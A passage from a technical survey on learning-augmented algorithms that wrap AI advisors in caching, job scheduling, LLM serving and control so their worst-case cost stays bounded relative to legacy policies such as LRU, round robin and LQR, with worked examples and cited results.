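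The cap begins to matter when the optimal policy's hit rate exceeds about 89%. Suppose the optimal policy misses 1% of requests, LRU misses 1.5%, and each miss goes to a database behind the cache.

| Eviction method | Largest share of requests that could reach the database |
|---|---|
| LRU, as measured | 1.5% |
| Advisor followed blindly | 100% |
| Guard, on average over its random choices | 8.8% |
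| Switching between the advisor and LRU | 3%, plus a constant number of misses |

Guard's cap rules out an outage caused by bad advice if the database can handle six times its normal load, but not if it can handle only three times.

The last row uses Wei's factor of two relative to LRU. Relative to the optimum, that wrapper's cap is 2k, or 32 for a cache of 16 items, which is much higher than Guard's. But for an operator who already runs LRU and knows its miss rate, the wrapper gives a stronger guarantee than Guard does.

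A cap can also be useful when it is too loose to plan with, because proving it requires a mechanism that detects mistakes and limits their consequences. That mechanism also helps in ordinary operation, and the measurements with LRB suggest that it can be more useful than the cap itself.

### YouTube's cache

YouTube has used a learned eviction policy in production since early 2022. *HALP* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the policy reduced the volume of data missing from the cache at peak times by an average of 9.1%, while using 1.8% more processor time. The policy runs in the fast memory of servers that deliver videos from locations in more than 200 countries and territories.

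When HALP needs to evict a chunk of video, LRU supplies four candidates. A small neural network compares these in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to pick the one viewers will probably need last. HALP evicts that chunk and moves the other three to the end of LRU's queue farthest from eviction. It then records which chunk in each pair viewers request first, and uses this to keep training the network on current traffic.

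Song and colleagues write that the LRU shortlist puts a lower limit on the quality of decisions. This is true of a single eviction, since the network can't evict a chunk that has just arrived. But the shortlist doesn't limit the total number of misses, as the X, B, A example showed.

HALP replaced a YouTube rule that scored each chunk by its past request rate and by whether a viewer had just reached its end. Because that rule was not LRU, even a proven cap on how much worse HALP could do than LRU would not have bounded how much worse it could do than the old rule.

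The engineers relied on careful measurement rather than a theorem. They worried that a policy that did well on average might do badly in a few locations and spoil the service for viewers there. Testing each location separately was difficult because even machines in the same rack, with the same hardware and similar traffic, had very different miss rates, so an apparent loss at one location could easily be chance.

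They therefore treated each measured change as the sum of a real effect and noise, and estimated how the real effect varies across all machines. For example, if the measured changes range from a 20% improvement to a 5% loss, noise alone might explain the losses, or a few locations might really be worse off. The estimated distribution can distinguish these cases, which an average can't. It is good evidence about the traffic YouTube had during the test, but it doesn't limit how much worse the new system could do on different traffic.

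### Caches for language models

A language model server keeps the processed form of earlier text in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). When a user asks a follow-up question, the server can reuse this instead of processing the conversation again. This memory is scarce, and common server software uses LRU to decide what to evict.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust and Efficient ML-Based GPU Caching for Modern Inference*, explain why Guard is hard to use here. The software stores conversations in a tree, where conversations with the same beginning share a branch, and it may evict only the ends of branches. Guard's phases don't fit this structure. They also have no maximum length, so Guard's record of evicted items can grow without limit.

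Their alternative, learning-augmented LRU, adjusts the length of a shortlist:

- A phase lasts until requests have arrived for k different items. At its start, the advisor may evict any item.
- If an item comes back that the advisor evicted earlier in the phase, the wrapper makes one eviction by LRU and halves the shortlist.
- From then on, the advisor may choose only among the items that LRU would evict soonest.

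In a cache of 1,000 items, four such mistakes shrink the shortlist from all 1,000 to 62. The next phase begins with full trust again. The consistency is 1, as with Guard.

The robustness bound is only of order k. The proof allows the wrapper about 2k misses in a phase where the optimum has one. With a cache of 1,000 items, that is a factor of 2,000, too large to be a useful cap. Chen and colleagues describe the wrapper as falling back to nearly LRU's performance, because LRU's competitive ratio is also of order k. But as with the degradation factor, similar worst-case ratios don't prove that the wrapper stays close to LRU on the same requests.

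On the workloads tested, the wrapper limited the losses from bad predictions. When the researchers cut the advisor's training history from 100,000 samples to 100, a cache that followed the advisor blindly performed far worse than LRU, while the wrapper stayed close to LRU. When they replaced some predictions with the worst possible ones, the blind cache had almost no hits even at modest error rates, while the wrapper's performance declined gradually.

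The researchers measured how long users wait for the first word of an answer in the slowest 1% of requests. With a well-trained advisor, this delay was 13.5% to 28.3% shorter than with LRU for the DeepSeek-R1 model on a company's conversation logs, and 6.0% to 10.7% shorter for a smaller model on artificial conversations. A fixed shortlist of four candidates, as in HALP, was equally safe with bad advice but gained little from good advice.

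### Let the model choose only the settings

In S4-FIFO, a cache by Xia and colleagues, the model adjusts the settings of simple queues but doesn't choose individual evictions. New items enter a small queue, and those that receive enough requests move to a main queue. A separate list records recently evicted items so that the cache can recognise any that return. The model sets only the queue sizes and the number of requests an item needs to move up.

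In the tests, the cache ran with default settings for the first 20% of each request log. The model then used the positions of the hits in the queues to pick one of 18 combinations of settings for the rest of the log. The researchers trained the model on 4,140 production logs and tested it on another 1,035. In training, the penalty for a wrong choice was the number of additional misses it caused, divided by the number of misses under FIFO, the simplest rule. The model therefore learned to avoid mistakes that added many misses more than those that added few or none.

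S4-FIFO's worst increase in misses over FIFO, the 0.8% mentioned earlier, was with a cache that could hold 10% of the data. The next best policy by this measure, an old rule called 2Q, had 4.3% more misses than FIFO on its worst log. LRB and a rule called LIRS had between 20% and 72% more on their worst logs. S4-FIFO also had the best average of the policies compared at this cache size. With a much smaller cache, its average was slightly behind that of the learned policy 3L-Cache.

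The model picked the best combination in only about 60% of cases. This did little harm because every combination is a sensible cache. A model that chooses individual evictions lacks this protection, since a series of bad choices can undo any benefit of the underlying rule.

Xia and colleagues measure robustness by the worst result on any production log rather than by the competitive ratio, because the request sequences behind that ratio rarely occur in practice. Their measure is much closer to what an operator wants to know than a cap of 8.8 or 2,000 times the optimum, but it depends on which logs are in the sample. If an operator's log were drawn at random from the same population, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of being worse than all 1,035 test logs. A company with several thousand caches should expect a few such cases, and the test can't show how bad they would be.

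An operator's log may also differ from the logs tested. About 65% of those came from Tencent's cloud storage, and the researchers left out logs with fewer than 100,000 different items. The miss rates come from simulation, although the researchers have also built the design into CacheLib, Meta's caching software.

Because there are only 18 combinations of settings, an operator can also replay an old log under each one, switching to it after the first 20% as in the tests, and note the worst result. No model that makes a single choice could have done worse on that log. This check needs no theorem, and it compares the AI directly with the legacy system on the operator's own requests.

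## Evidence from scheduling

A bad eviction causes one cache miss, whereas a scheduler that runs the wrong job first can delay every other job. But a scheduler can often pause a job, which allows a strong guarantee relative to the legacy system.

In the standard problem, for which Khodak and colleagues learned λ, n jobs of unknown length share one machine, and the goal is to minimize the sum of their completion times. A job's length becomes known only when it finishes, and the machine can pause and resume jobs without losing time. Someone who knew the lengths would run the shortest job first. For a 1-hour job and a 10-hour job, this gives completion times of 1 and 11 hours, a total of 12. The opposite order gives a total of 21.

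The legacy system is round robin, which divides the machine equally among all unfinished jobs. In this example it finishes the short job after 2 hours and the long one after 11, for a total completion time of 13 hours. Round robin's total is always less than twice OPT, and no deterministic rule without advice can guarantee a better ratio when there are many jobs. The advisor predicts the length of each job, and someone who trusts it completely runs the jobs in order of predicted length, shortest first. If the advisor mistakes the longest job for the shortest, the total can be almost n times OPT.

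### Split the machine between the advice and round robin

The wrapper of Kumar and colleagues gives a share s of the machine to the job that the advisor thinks is shortest. All unfinished jobs, including that one, divide the rest equally. A larger s means more trust, so s corresponds to 1 − λ. With s = 1/2, the two jobs finish as follows:

| Method | Short job finishes | Long job finishes | Total |
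|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Wrapper, right advice | 1.33 | 11 | 12.33 |
| Wrapper, wrong advice | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Wrong advice alone | 11 | 10 | 21 |

The cap relative to round robin has a short proof. Round robin keeps a share 1 − s of the machine, so if the advisor's share did nothing useful, every completion time would be 1/(1 − s) times as long. Any work done in the advisor's share shortens the remaining jobs, and shorter jobs never raise round robin's total. Writing RR(x) for the cost of round robin on the same jobs,

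ALG(x, y) ≤ RR(x) / (1 − s).

Applying the same argument to the advisor's share gives a consistency of 1/s. Since round robin's objective value is at most twice OPT, the robustness is 2/(1 − s).

If the advisor has the order right, the wrapper does no worse than round robin at any s, because when a shorter job finishes, the longer jobs have received no more time than they would have under round robin. Both known consistency bounds understate this benefit. The bound above is below round robin's 2 only if s is above 1/2, and the robustness is then above 4. Kumar and colleagues also prove a tighter bound of (1 + s)/(2s), which is below 2 if s is above 1/3, and the robustness is then above 3.

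The cap relative to round robin is more useful to a deployer. It applies to the same jobs and has no additive term, and the wrapper doesn't have to simulate round robin or measure its cost. If the deployer allows a 10% loss, s can be 1/11. The next table gives the costs for 99 one-hour jobs and one 1,000-hour job, where the wrong advice puts the long job first.

| Share following the advice | Total, right advice | Total, wrong advice | Cap relative to round robin |
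|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (round robin) | 10,999 | 10,999 | 1 |
| 1/11 | 10,174 (−7.5%) | 11,989 (+9%) | 1.1 |
| 1/3 | 8,524 (−22.5%) | 15,949 (+45%) | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 7,699 (−30%) | 20,899 (+90%) | 2 |
| 1 (advice alone) | 6,049 (−45%) | 104,950 (+854%) | none |

With a 10% allowance, the wrapper can save 7.5% here, while the skier could gain almost nothing with the same allowance. This saving isn't apparent from the consistency formula, which gives 6 for s = 1/11. The advisor also doesn't have to be right as often when the share is small. If its advice is always one of these two orders, it has to be right 55% of the time for the wrapper to beat round robin on average at s = 1/11, and 75% at s = 1/2.

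Kumar and colleagues simulated 50 jobs whose lengths ranged from 1 to 22,352, with random noise in the predictions. Following the advice alone worked very well when errors were small but got worse quickly as they grew. The wrapper with s = 1/2 did no worse than round robin even when the errors were very large. Its cap would have allowed twice round robin's total completion time, but random errors rarely produce the order an adversary would choose, with the longest job first.

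### How close the wrapper comes to the limit

Wei and Zhang proved a lower bound for scheduling with the same kind of argument as for ski rental. Suppose the advisor predicts two jobs of one hour each, and the scheduler has a consistency of 1.1. If the prediction is right, the optimal total completion time is 1 + 2 = 3 hours, so the scheduler's total can be at most 3.3. Working on the second job before the first is finished delays the first, so the scheduler can give the second job at most 0.3 hours before then. But the second job may turn out to need only slightly more than 0.3 hours. Both jobs then finish at about 1.3 hours, for a total of 2.6, while the optimum is 0.3 + 1.3 = 1.6. The robustness is therefore at least 2.6/1.6, or about 1.63, compared with 1.33 for round robin with two jobs. Wei and Zhang also give an algorithm that attains this limit for two jobs.

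With more jobs, their formula requires a robustness of up to 2.77 at the same consistency. The proven robustness of the time-sharing wrapper is 12, and *Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Progress Bars* (2025) lowered the best known figure only to 11. Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, settled the question for deterministic schedulers and any number of jobs. The best possible robustness at a consistency of 1.1 is about 3.57. For a given robustness R above 2, the best consistency is

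R · (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R+2))).

| Robustness | Proven consistency of time sharing | Best possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.01 |

The algorithm gives round robin time only when the cap requires it. It tracks the cost so far, F, which grows by one for every hour that each unfinished job waits, and calculates Φ, the optimal cost if every unfinished job were to end at that moment. It runs the advisor's next job alone as long as F stays within R · Φ, and otherwise shares the machine with the waiting jobs. Suppose there are ten jobs and the scheduler spends the first hour on one of them. F is then 10, but if all ten were about to end, Φ would be only 1. With a cap of 3, the scheduler therefore has to start sharing much earlier. Any deterministic scheduler with that cap must obey the same limit, since the jobs might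 all end at that moment.

This looks far better than time sharing only when compared with OPT. With two jobs, even the worst order has a total completion time less than twice OPT, so the new algorithm with a cap of 3 follows the advice. For the jobs of 1 and 10 hours, wrong advice then leads to a total of 21, which is 62% more than round robin's 13. Time sharing with the same cap of 3 has s = 1/3 and a total of 14, and its total is never more than 1.5 times round robin's. An operator who already runs round robin may therefore prefer time sharing, the older wrapper, even though it is far from the frontier.

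Benomar and Perchet tested their algorithm, with its cap set to 3, on simulated sets of 100 jobs. With accurate forecasts, its average cost was 3% to 9% above OPT. For jobs with an average length of 1, the average cost was still only 53% above OPT when the forecast noise had a standard deviation of about 1.4. When the noise was extreme and a few jobs were very long, the algorithm did worse than time sharing but stayed below its cap. Nobody has yet proved how its guarantee worsens with small forecast errors.

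*Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2026) gives a rival method that is brittle. The method starts with round robin, switches to the predicted order once it has used up the extra delay that the consistency allows, and goes back to round robin at the first wrong forecast. For any fixed number of jobs, its robustness is within a factor of 1.5 of the best possible. But in Benomar and Perchet's simulation, it did no better than round robin when there was any noise. The paper also gives a version that tolerates errors up to a chosen size, in exchange for a slightly higher cap.

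Randomisation can improve the tradeoff further if the advisor predicts job lengths. Benomar and Perchet's formula gives a randomised scheduler a consistency of about 1.09 when its expected competitive ratio is capped at 3, compared with 1.16 for a deterministic one. The randomised scheduler also returns to round robin at the first wrong prediction.

### Predict the order instead of the lengths

Running the shortest job first requires knowing only how the jobs rank by length, so an advisor that overestimates every job by 20% still gives a perfect schedule. Benomar and Perchet's algorithm uses only the predicted order, and they prove that exact lengths wouldn't improve the deterministic frontier. An operator can therefore train a model to rank jobs, which may be easier than estimating how long each one takes.

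The order also leads to a better measure of error. Lindermayr and Megow (2022), in *Permutation Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, take every pair of jobs that the advisor puts in the wrong order and add up the differences in their lengths. On one machine, the result η is exactly the extra cost of following the advice. The bound for the time-sharing wrapper becomes

min{ (1/s) · (1 + η/OPT), 2/(1 − s) }.

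The total error in the predicted job lengths, which Kumar and colleagues use, can overstate or understate how much bad predictions increase the sum of completion times. Suppose ten jobs take 1, 2, … , 10 hours and the advisor predicts 0, 1, … , 9. The total error is 10 hours, but the predicted order is right, so the sum doesn't increase. Now suppose nine jobs take one hour each and the tenth takes 100, and the advisor predicts every length correctly except the tenth, which it predicts as 0. The total error is 100 hours, but running the long job first adds 891 hours to the sum.

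The older bound also depends on the shortest job, because it measures errors in units no longer than that job. With 100 jobs, an average error of ten minutes and a shortest job of one second, the bound for following the advice is 1,201 times OPT, even though the number of jobs already guarantees a factor of 100. Zhao and colleagues point out that two smoothness curves are comparable only if they use the same error measure, scaling and benchmark.

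### Several machines and later arrivals

Lindermayr and Megow extend time sharing to clusters, but their caps relative to OPT are much looser. For identical machines and jobs that arrive over time, s = 1/2 gives a consistency of 4 and a robustness of 6. If each job runs at different speeds on different machines, consistency is about 11.7 and robustness is about 256.

The cap relative to the legacy system is still 1/(1 − s), or 2 at s = 1/2, because the proof doesn't depend on the legacy system's competitive ratio. The proof does require that shortening a job never raises the legacy scheduler's total. Round robin has this property, but an operator would have to check for it in a scheduler with complicated priority rules.

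The guarantee is much weaker when jobs arrive over time, because it counts completion times from the start of the run rather than from each job's arrival. If a one-hour job arrives at hour 1,000 and the legacy system finishes it at hour 1,001, a 10% allowance permits the wrapper to finish it at hour 1,101. Such delays can happen in Lindermayr and Megow's construction, where each part of the wrapper runs on a slowed-down clock and ignores a job until that clock reaches the job's arrival time. With s = 1/11, round robin's clock reaches hour 1,000 at actual hour 1,100. The guarantee is therefore useful for a nightly batch of jobs, but almost worthless for a service that runs all year.

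### Serving language models

Servers that run language models have a similar problem, because a model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's length is unknown until it ends. Most of these servers take requests in order of arrival, so a long answer can delay many short ones. The legacy system here is therefore first come, first served, and a cap relative to round robin wouldn't apply to it.

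Even an ideal advisor can't know an answer's length from the prompt, because the model picks its words partly at random. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. On average, the 90th percentile of length was 4.6 times the median for the same prompt, and the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median. A consistency figure therefore describes a situation that never arises if the advisor sees only the prompt. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) adds that training on one sampled answer per prompt gives the advisor the wrong target. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) instead updates the forecast while the model is writing.

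Zheng and colleagues predict a whole distribution of answer lengths. Their predictor explained 82% of the variation in the typical-length parameter and 76% in the spread parameter. The scheduler ranks requests by expected length plus a penalty based on the average length of the longest 10% of possible answers. The penalty grows with the queue because a long answer then delays more people. Compared with the best of three strong baselines, the scheduler reduced the time per token by a factor of 2.31 for chatbots and processed 1.42 times as much work when generating data offline.

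These are large gains, but the paper's theorem concerns the distribution of answer lengths, not the delay the scheduler can cause. If the predictor mistakes a long request for a short one, that request still blocks the queue. The scheduler multiplies a waiting request's score by 0.9 every 30 seconds, so a request whose score starts at eight times that of new arrivals overtakes them after about ten minutes. This reduces the risk of endless waiting, but it doesn't limit the delay relative to first come, first served.

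Underestimated lengths can also exhaust the server's memory, since each answer uses more memory as it grows. *MAPS* (2026) found that its uncalibrated predictor severely underestimated the length of some answers. Calibrated upper limits made underestimates much less frequent and the remaining ones smaller. But if the server reserves memory for the longest plausible answer, it can handle fewer requests at once.

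Chen, Ye and Zhou (2025), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty*, prove how much this caution can increase delay. Their advisor gives a range for the length of each answer. If the upper end is ten times the lower end, a scheduler that reserves memory for the upper end can have a total delay at least 20 times that of a scheduler that is given the true lengths and runs the shortest first. Their better method starts with the lower end as its estimate and raises it as the answer grows. If memory runs out, it cancels some requests and restarts them later. The ratio of its total delay to that of the scheduler given the true lengths grows only with the logarithm of the upper end divided by the lower end. In simulations based on real conversations, the two schedulers had similar delays.

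This worst-case bound holds only if the true lengths fall within the predicted ranges. An operator can ensure this by setting the range from one token to the server's maximum length. If that maximum is 4,096 tokens, its natural logarithm is about 8.3, which the theorem multiplies by an unspecified constant. The result does not cover first come, first served, and it assumes all requests are waiting at the start.

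An operator could imitate time sharing by reserving, say, ten-elevenths of the server to process requests in order of arrival. But the proof of the 10% cap wouldn't automatically carry over, because requests on such a server compete for memory and the speed of each depends on what else is running. Pausing a request also adds overhead, whereas Kumar and colleagues assume it adds none. They point out that no useful guarantee is possible without pausing.

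### Schedulers written by AI

AI can also write a scheduling rule instead of giving advice while the scheduler runs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a coding agent in which language models propose programs and automated evaluators score them. It produced a heuristic for Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) studies the same approach for other systems problems, including scheduling database transactions and running jobs with deadlines on discounted cloud machines.

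A good score from an evaluator doesn't limit how much worse a heuristic can do than the legacy system, but a finished heuristic is easier to check than a live advisor because its code stays the same. An operator can test it by replaying old logs, as with the 18 settings of S4-FIFO, unless the heuristic changes which jobs users submit.

A simple wrapper around the AI's rule can sometimes supply the missing cap. Suppose a job needs 10 hours of computing and is due in 15. The legacy system rents a reliable machine at 1 an hour and pays 10. The AI's rule may use a discounted machine at 0.30 an hour, which the provider can withdraw at any time. The wrapper follows the AI's rule until the time left equals the work left, then moves the job to the reliable machine. If the job keeps its progress when it moves and switching takes no time, the job always meets the deadline. The AI's rule can waste at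 most five hours on discounted machines, so the total is at most 11.50, or 15% above the legacy cost. If the discounted machine stays available and the rule uses it throughout, the job costs 3.

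## Evidence from control

A scheduler's mistake has no further effect once the delayed jobs have finished. A controller, however, steers a physical system such as a server hall, a battery or a robot, where a bad action changes the starting state for every later action.

Suppose the controller of a server hall chooses a temperature adjustment each hour. The hall's deviation from its target, in degrees, then changes as follows:

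next deviation = deviation + adjustment + disturbance.

The disturbance is whatever the controller doesn't cause, such as heat from new computing jobs. The penalty for each hour is the square of the deviation plus twice the square of the adjustment. Control engineers call this linear quadratic control because the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and a disturbance, and the penalties are squares. The legacy system in this example is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard rule when nobody can forecast the disturbances. Here it removes half of the current deviation every hour. It is stable, meaning that the deviation shrinks to zero when no new disturbances arrive.

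Now an advisor forecasts that new jobs will add 8 degrees in the third hour. A controller that trusts the forecast cools the hall beforehand, in steps of 1, 1.5 and 2.75 degrees. If the surge comes, its total cost is 44, compared with 128 for the legacy controller, which only reacts afterwards. If the surge doesn't come, the hall ends up 5.25 degrees too cold and the total cost is 84, compared with zero for the legacy controller. About two-thirds of the 84 comes after the mistake is discovered, because the hall still has to return to its target, whereas a wrong eviction from a cache causes one miss.

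In some systems, errors grow when left alone. A deviation that increases by half every hour is 58 times as large after ten hours, and the hourly cost is over 3,000 times as high.

Even without AI, guarantees get worse when costs depend on more of the past. In *Online Optimization with Memory and Competitive Control*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2020) study a controller that follows a moving target and is penalized for being off target and for its own motion. With equal weights on the two penalties, their method's total cost is at most 1.62 times OPT if the motion penalty is on speed, which depends on one earlier position. The bound rises to 9.1 if the penalty is on acceleration, which depends on two, and to 49 if it is on changes in acceleration. They also prove that no method can have a bound that grows more slowly. A legacy controller for a machine with a lot of inertia may therefore have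 a very loose bound itself.

### Blend the forecast with the legacy controller

The first consistency and robustness bounds for control came from Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*. Their wrapper blends two actions. In their paper a trust parameter of 1 means full trust. Converted to the convention used here, the rule is

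action = (1 − λ) · (action that trusts the forecast) + λ · (legacy action).

In the server hall, it has these total costs:

| λ | Surge comes | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (legacy) | 128 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 112 | 0.84 |
| 1/2 | 65 | 21 |
| 0 (full trust) | 44 | 84 |

At λ = 1/2, the wrapper gets three-quarters of the possible saving and risks a quarter of the possible loss. This is because costs are squared, so a small step away from the legacy action does little harm if it is wrong. If a share q of the forecasts are false alarms, setting λ = q minimizes the average cost, which is then lower than the legacy controller's for any q below 1.

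The general bound is

ALG/OPT ≤ 1 + 2h · min{ λ²/C + (1 − λ)² · ε/OPT, 1/C + (1 − λ)² · W/OPT }.

Here ε is the total squared error of the forecasts and W is their total squared size, both weighted by how strongly each disturbance affects later control. The constants h and C depend on the system, and for the hall they are 1/4 and 1/8. Li and colleagues give a consistency of 1 + hλ²/C when forecasts are perfect. For the hall, this is 1 + 2λ², which equals 3 for the legacy controller.

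The second term in the braces resembles the cap in ski rental, but it grows with the size of the forecasts. A false alarm of 80 degrees does a hundred times as much damage as one of 8. The deployer can limit this damage by cutting off forecasts at the largest physically possible disturbance, which the paper assumes exists.

The cap also has OPT, the optimal cost, in the denominator. In the false alarm, OPT is zero, so the ratio is infinite for every λ below 1, even at λ = 0.9, where the loss is only 0.84. The paper assumes OPT is positive, but its cap is useful only where disturbances keep OPT well above zero.

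Li and colleagues show that consistency and robustness alone are too easy to achieve, though they don't prove a lower bound on the tradeoff. A simple rule follows the forecasts completely until their accumulated error passes a tiny threshold, then ignores them for good. Its consistency is 1, and over a long run its robustness approaches the best ratio possible without forecasts. But the rule is brittle, because one small error is enough to make it stop using the forecasts. It can also lose a fixed amount before it detects the error, and that amount is negligible only if the run is long and OPT keeps growing.

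### When the optimum costs nothing

The infinite ratio in the false alarm is unavoidable. Rutten and colleagues prove this for a controller whose cost in each round is the distance of its setting from the best one, plus the square of any change in its setting. Suppose the system is at rest with zero cost, and the advisor forecasts that the best setting will move in the last round. Because changes are squared, the ideal response is to start early and take small steps. But if the best setting never moves, OPT is zero and any early step makes the ratio infinite. A wrapper with a finite cap on the ratio therefore has to stay still until the change arrives, as it would without an advisor.

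If later costs can be arbitrarily steep, no wrapper with a finite cap can have better consistency than the best ratio without advice. RCL, the projection method, stays within this limit by copying the legacy system until that system incurs a cost.

Li, Yang and Ren (2022), in *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs*, give up the finite cap to benefit from good advice. In each round, their wrapper picks the setting that minimizes a weighted sum of four quantities: the setting's cost, the squared change from the previous setting, the squared distance from the setting that is best at the moment, and the squared distance from the AI's proposal. Without the last term, the wrapper is ROBD, the legacy controller in the test of RCL. Let θ be the weight of the AI's proposal divided by the weight of the previous setting, so a larger θ means more trust in the AI. Let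 ρ, the AI's error, be the total squared distance between its proposals and the optimal settings, divided by OPT.

In their simulation, a change costs ten times as much as a deviation of the same size. Their formula then gives these bounds on the ratio to OPT:

| θ | Bound with perfect advice | Increase per unit of ρ | Bound is better than ROBD's if ρ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ROBD) | 3.70 | 0 | n/a |
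| 0.2 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 25 | 0.10 |

Li and colleagues cite the impossibility proof to explain why their bound keeps growing with the error. But the proof gives a much weaker result for the costs in their own simulation, because those costs can't become arbitrarily steep. Repeating the argument with these costs shows only that a wrapper with a finite cap can't have a consistency below about 1.25, so a better method may exist for them.

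The AI is trained on the cost after the wrapper has corrected its proposals, an approach that also helped in the tests of RCL. Training also penalizes proposals that are far from optimal before correction. Without this penalty, the AI could learn to make poor proposals that happen to work after correction, which would weaken the bound because it depends on ρ.

The test simulated a data centre that reduces its power use when wind and solar power fall short. The researchers trained the AI on weather records from January and February 2015, used March for tuning, and tested it on the other nine months. Their combination had a lower average cost than either the AI alone or ROBD, and its worst ratio in the test was not much higher than ROBD's. Putting the same wrapper around a separately trained AI gave a higher average cost than the AI alone, as did using a switching wrapper. The low worst ratio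 comes from nine months of one year's weather, so it can't replace the missing cap.

### Learn the trust from past errors

Unlike the skier, the server hall's controller can measure forecast errors during the run. It calculates each hour's disturbance an hour later by subtracting its own adjustment from the change in temperature, and it can then update λ.

In every round, the self-tuning rule of Li and colleagues for linear quadratic control looks back at all disturbances and forecasts so far and picks the λ that would have led to the lowest cost. Suppose jobs heat the hall by 1 degree every hour, but the advisor always forecasts 4. The optimal cost is 2 an hour. The legacy controller settles at 2 degrees above target and has a cost of 6, while a controller that fully trusts the forecast has a cost of 38. Because a quarter of the forecast is right, the self-tuning rule sets λ to 3/4, and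 its cost soon reaches 2 an hour. An advisor that is always wrong by the same factor is thus as useful as a perfect one, provided it overestimates.

The competitive ratio of the self-tuning rule is at most

1 + 2h · ε/(OPT + Cε) + a term for variation.

For the hall, the first two terms together never exceed 5, however large the forecast error. The last term grows with the square of the variation in the disturbances and forecasts, divided by OPT, so it is zero if both are constant. If the heat alternates between +1 and −1 degree every hour, the last term grows in proportion to the length of the run and the bound becomes useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight when variation is high.

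The researchers tested the rule in three simulations. In the first, a robot followed a cloud-shaped path and learned each point just before it had to move. The second involved batteries at a charging station, with one run based on a real day's demand. In these two, they drew random forecast errors several times and reported the worst result, which is a harder test than an average, though an adversary could do more damage. The ratio for any fixed λ rose in proportion to the error, while the self-tuning rule stayed close to the best fixed λ at each error level. The third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. This system isn't linear, but the rule still worked well with a linear approximation.

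A later method, from *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025), removes the variation term. It blends forecasts instead of actions. One forecast comes from the AI and the other is a cautious default, such as "no disturbance". A planner then works out the best actions for the next k rounds, carries out the first and plans again in the next round, a procedure called model predictive control. The method also works for nonlinear systems and systems with limits on the state, such as a maximum temperature.

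The trust changes by a small step each round, based on the forecast made k rounds earlier, which is the latest one whose errors are all known. The bound depends on the error of the best fixed blend of the two forecasts, which can't exceed the error of the better one. It also includes a term for the loss incurred while learning the trust. If forecasts cover 24 hours, the per-hour value of this term falls by a factor of nearly eight between the end of the first week and the end of the first year. As before, the cap is a constant only if OPT keeps growing during the run. For linear quadratic control, Li proves the bound is tight.

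In a simulation, a planner that relied entirely on the AI's forecasts had higher control costs and behaved more erratically as the forecast errors grew. The cost of Li's method was close to LQR's when the errors were large and close to the planner's when they were small. The older self-tuning rule performed similarly, so the new method's main advantage is that its theorem covers a wider range of systems.

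The method keeps the system within its limits at any level of trust in the AI advisor. This guarantee assumes that an action that is safe under one possible disturbance is safe under all of them. An operator would have to establish this by conventional engineering before using the method.

### Two stable controllers can make an unstable one

In linear quadratic control, both actions in the blend respond to the current deviation in the same way, and the forecast only adds a fixed amount, so the blend is as stable as the legacy controller. An AI that chooses its own actions may respond to deviations differently, which can make blending dangerous.

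Suppose two neighbouring halls are each 1 degree above target, and no new disturbances arrive. Under the legacy controller, hall A's next deviation is four times hall B's current one, and hall B's next deviation is zero. The AI does the same with the halls reversed. The table gives the deviations of A and B:

| Controller | Start | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
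| Legacy | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| AI | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Equal blend | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 8, 8 |
| Alternating every hour | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 16 | 64, 0 |

Each controller causes an overshoot in one hall and corrects it in the next hour. A blend of the two controllers never completes the correction, so the deviations double every hour. Switching between them every hour is even worse, although staying with either one for two hours would bring both halls back to target. A switching wrapper designed for caches can therefore destabilize a physical system even if each controller works well on its own.

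Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that for almost any linear controller and any fixed blend, there is a second stable controller that makes the blend unstable. The proof requires a system with at least two state variables and an actuator for each. Testing the AI and the legacy controller separately therefore can't establish that the blend is safe.

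The remedy is to shift control only from the AI to the legacy controller, an LQR based on a rough linear model, and never back. The wrapper starts with full trust in the AI, λ = 0, and raises λ by at least a fixed step in every round until the system has settled at its target or the legacy controller has full control. With a step of 0.01, the legacy controller takes over completely after at most 100 rounds. The wrapper can raise λ faster if past data suggest that the AI is doing badly. An unstable blend can therefore last only for a limited time.

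The stability proof requires the linear model to be fairly accurate. In the single-hall example, the part of the system that the model leaves out must change by less than a third of a degree for each degree of deviation. The stability guarantee is also weak, because the wrapper counts as stable even if the AI lets deviations grow for many rounds, as long as they shrink once the legacy controller has taken over. The paper bounds the cost only for an AI that is already close to optimal, so it gives no limit for a bad one.

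The one-way rule suits a task with a clear end, such as bringing a machine back to its target after a disturbance. In a server hall with new disturbances every hour, the rule would eventually switch permanently to the legacy controller, even if the AI were excellent.

Li and colleagues first tested the wrapper on the pole-balancing task, with four ready-made AI controllers and an LQR whose model had twice the true masses. Two of the AI controllers became unstable when the pole started at a large angle, but the wrapper kept it under control. They then simulated car charging with an AI trained on records from before the COVID-19 pandemic:

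| Test period | Reward, AI alone | Reward, wrapper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
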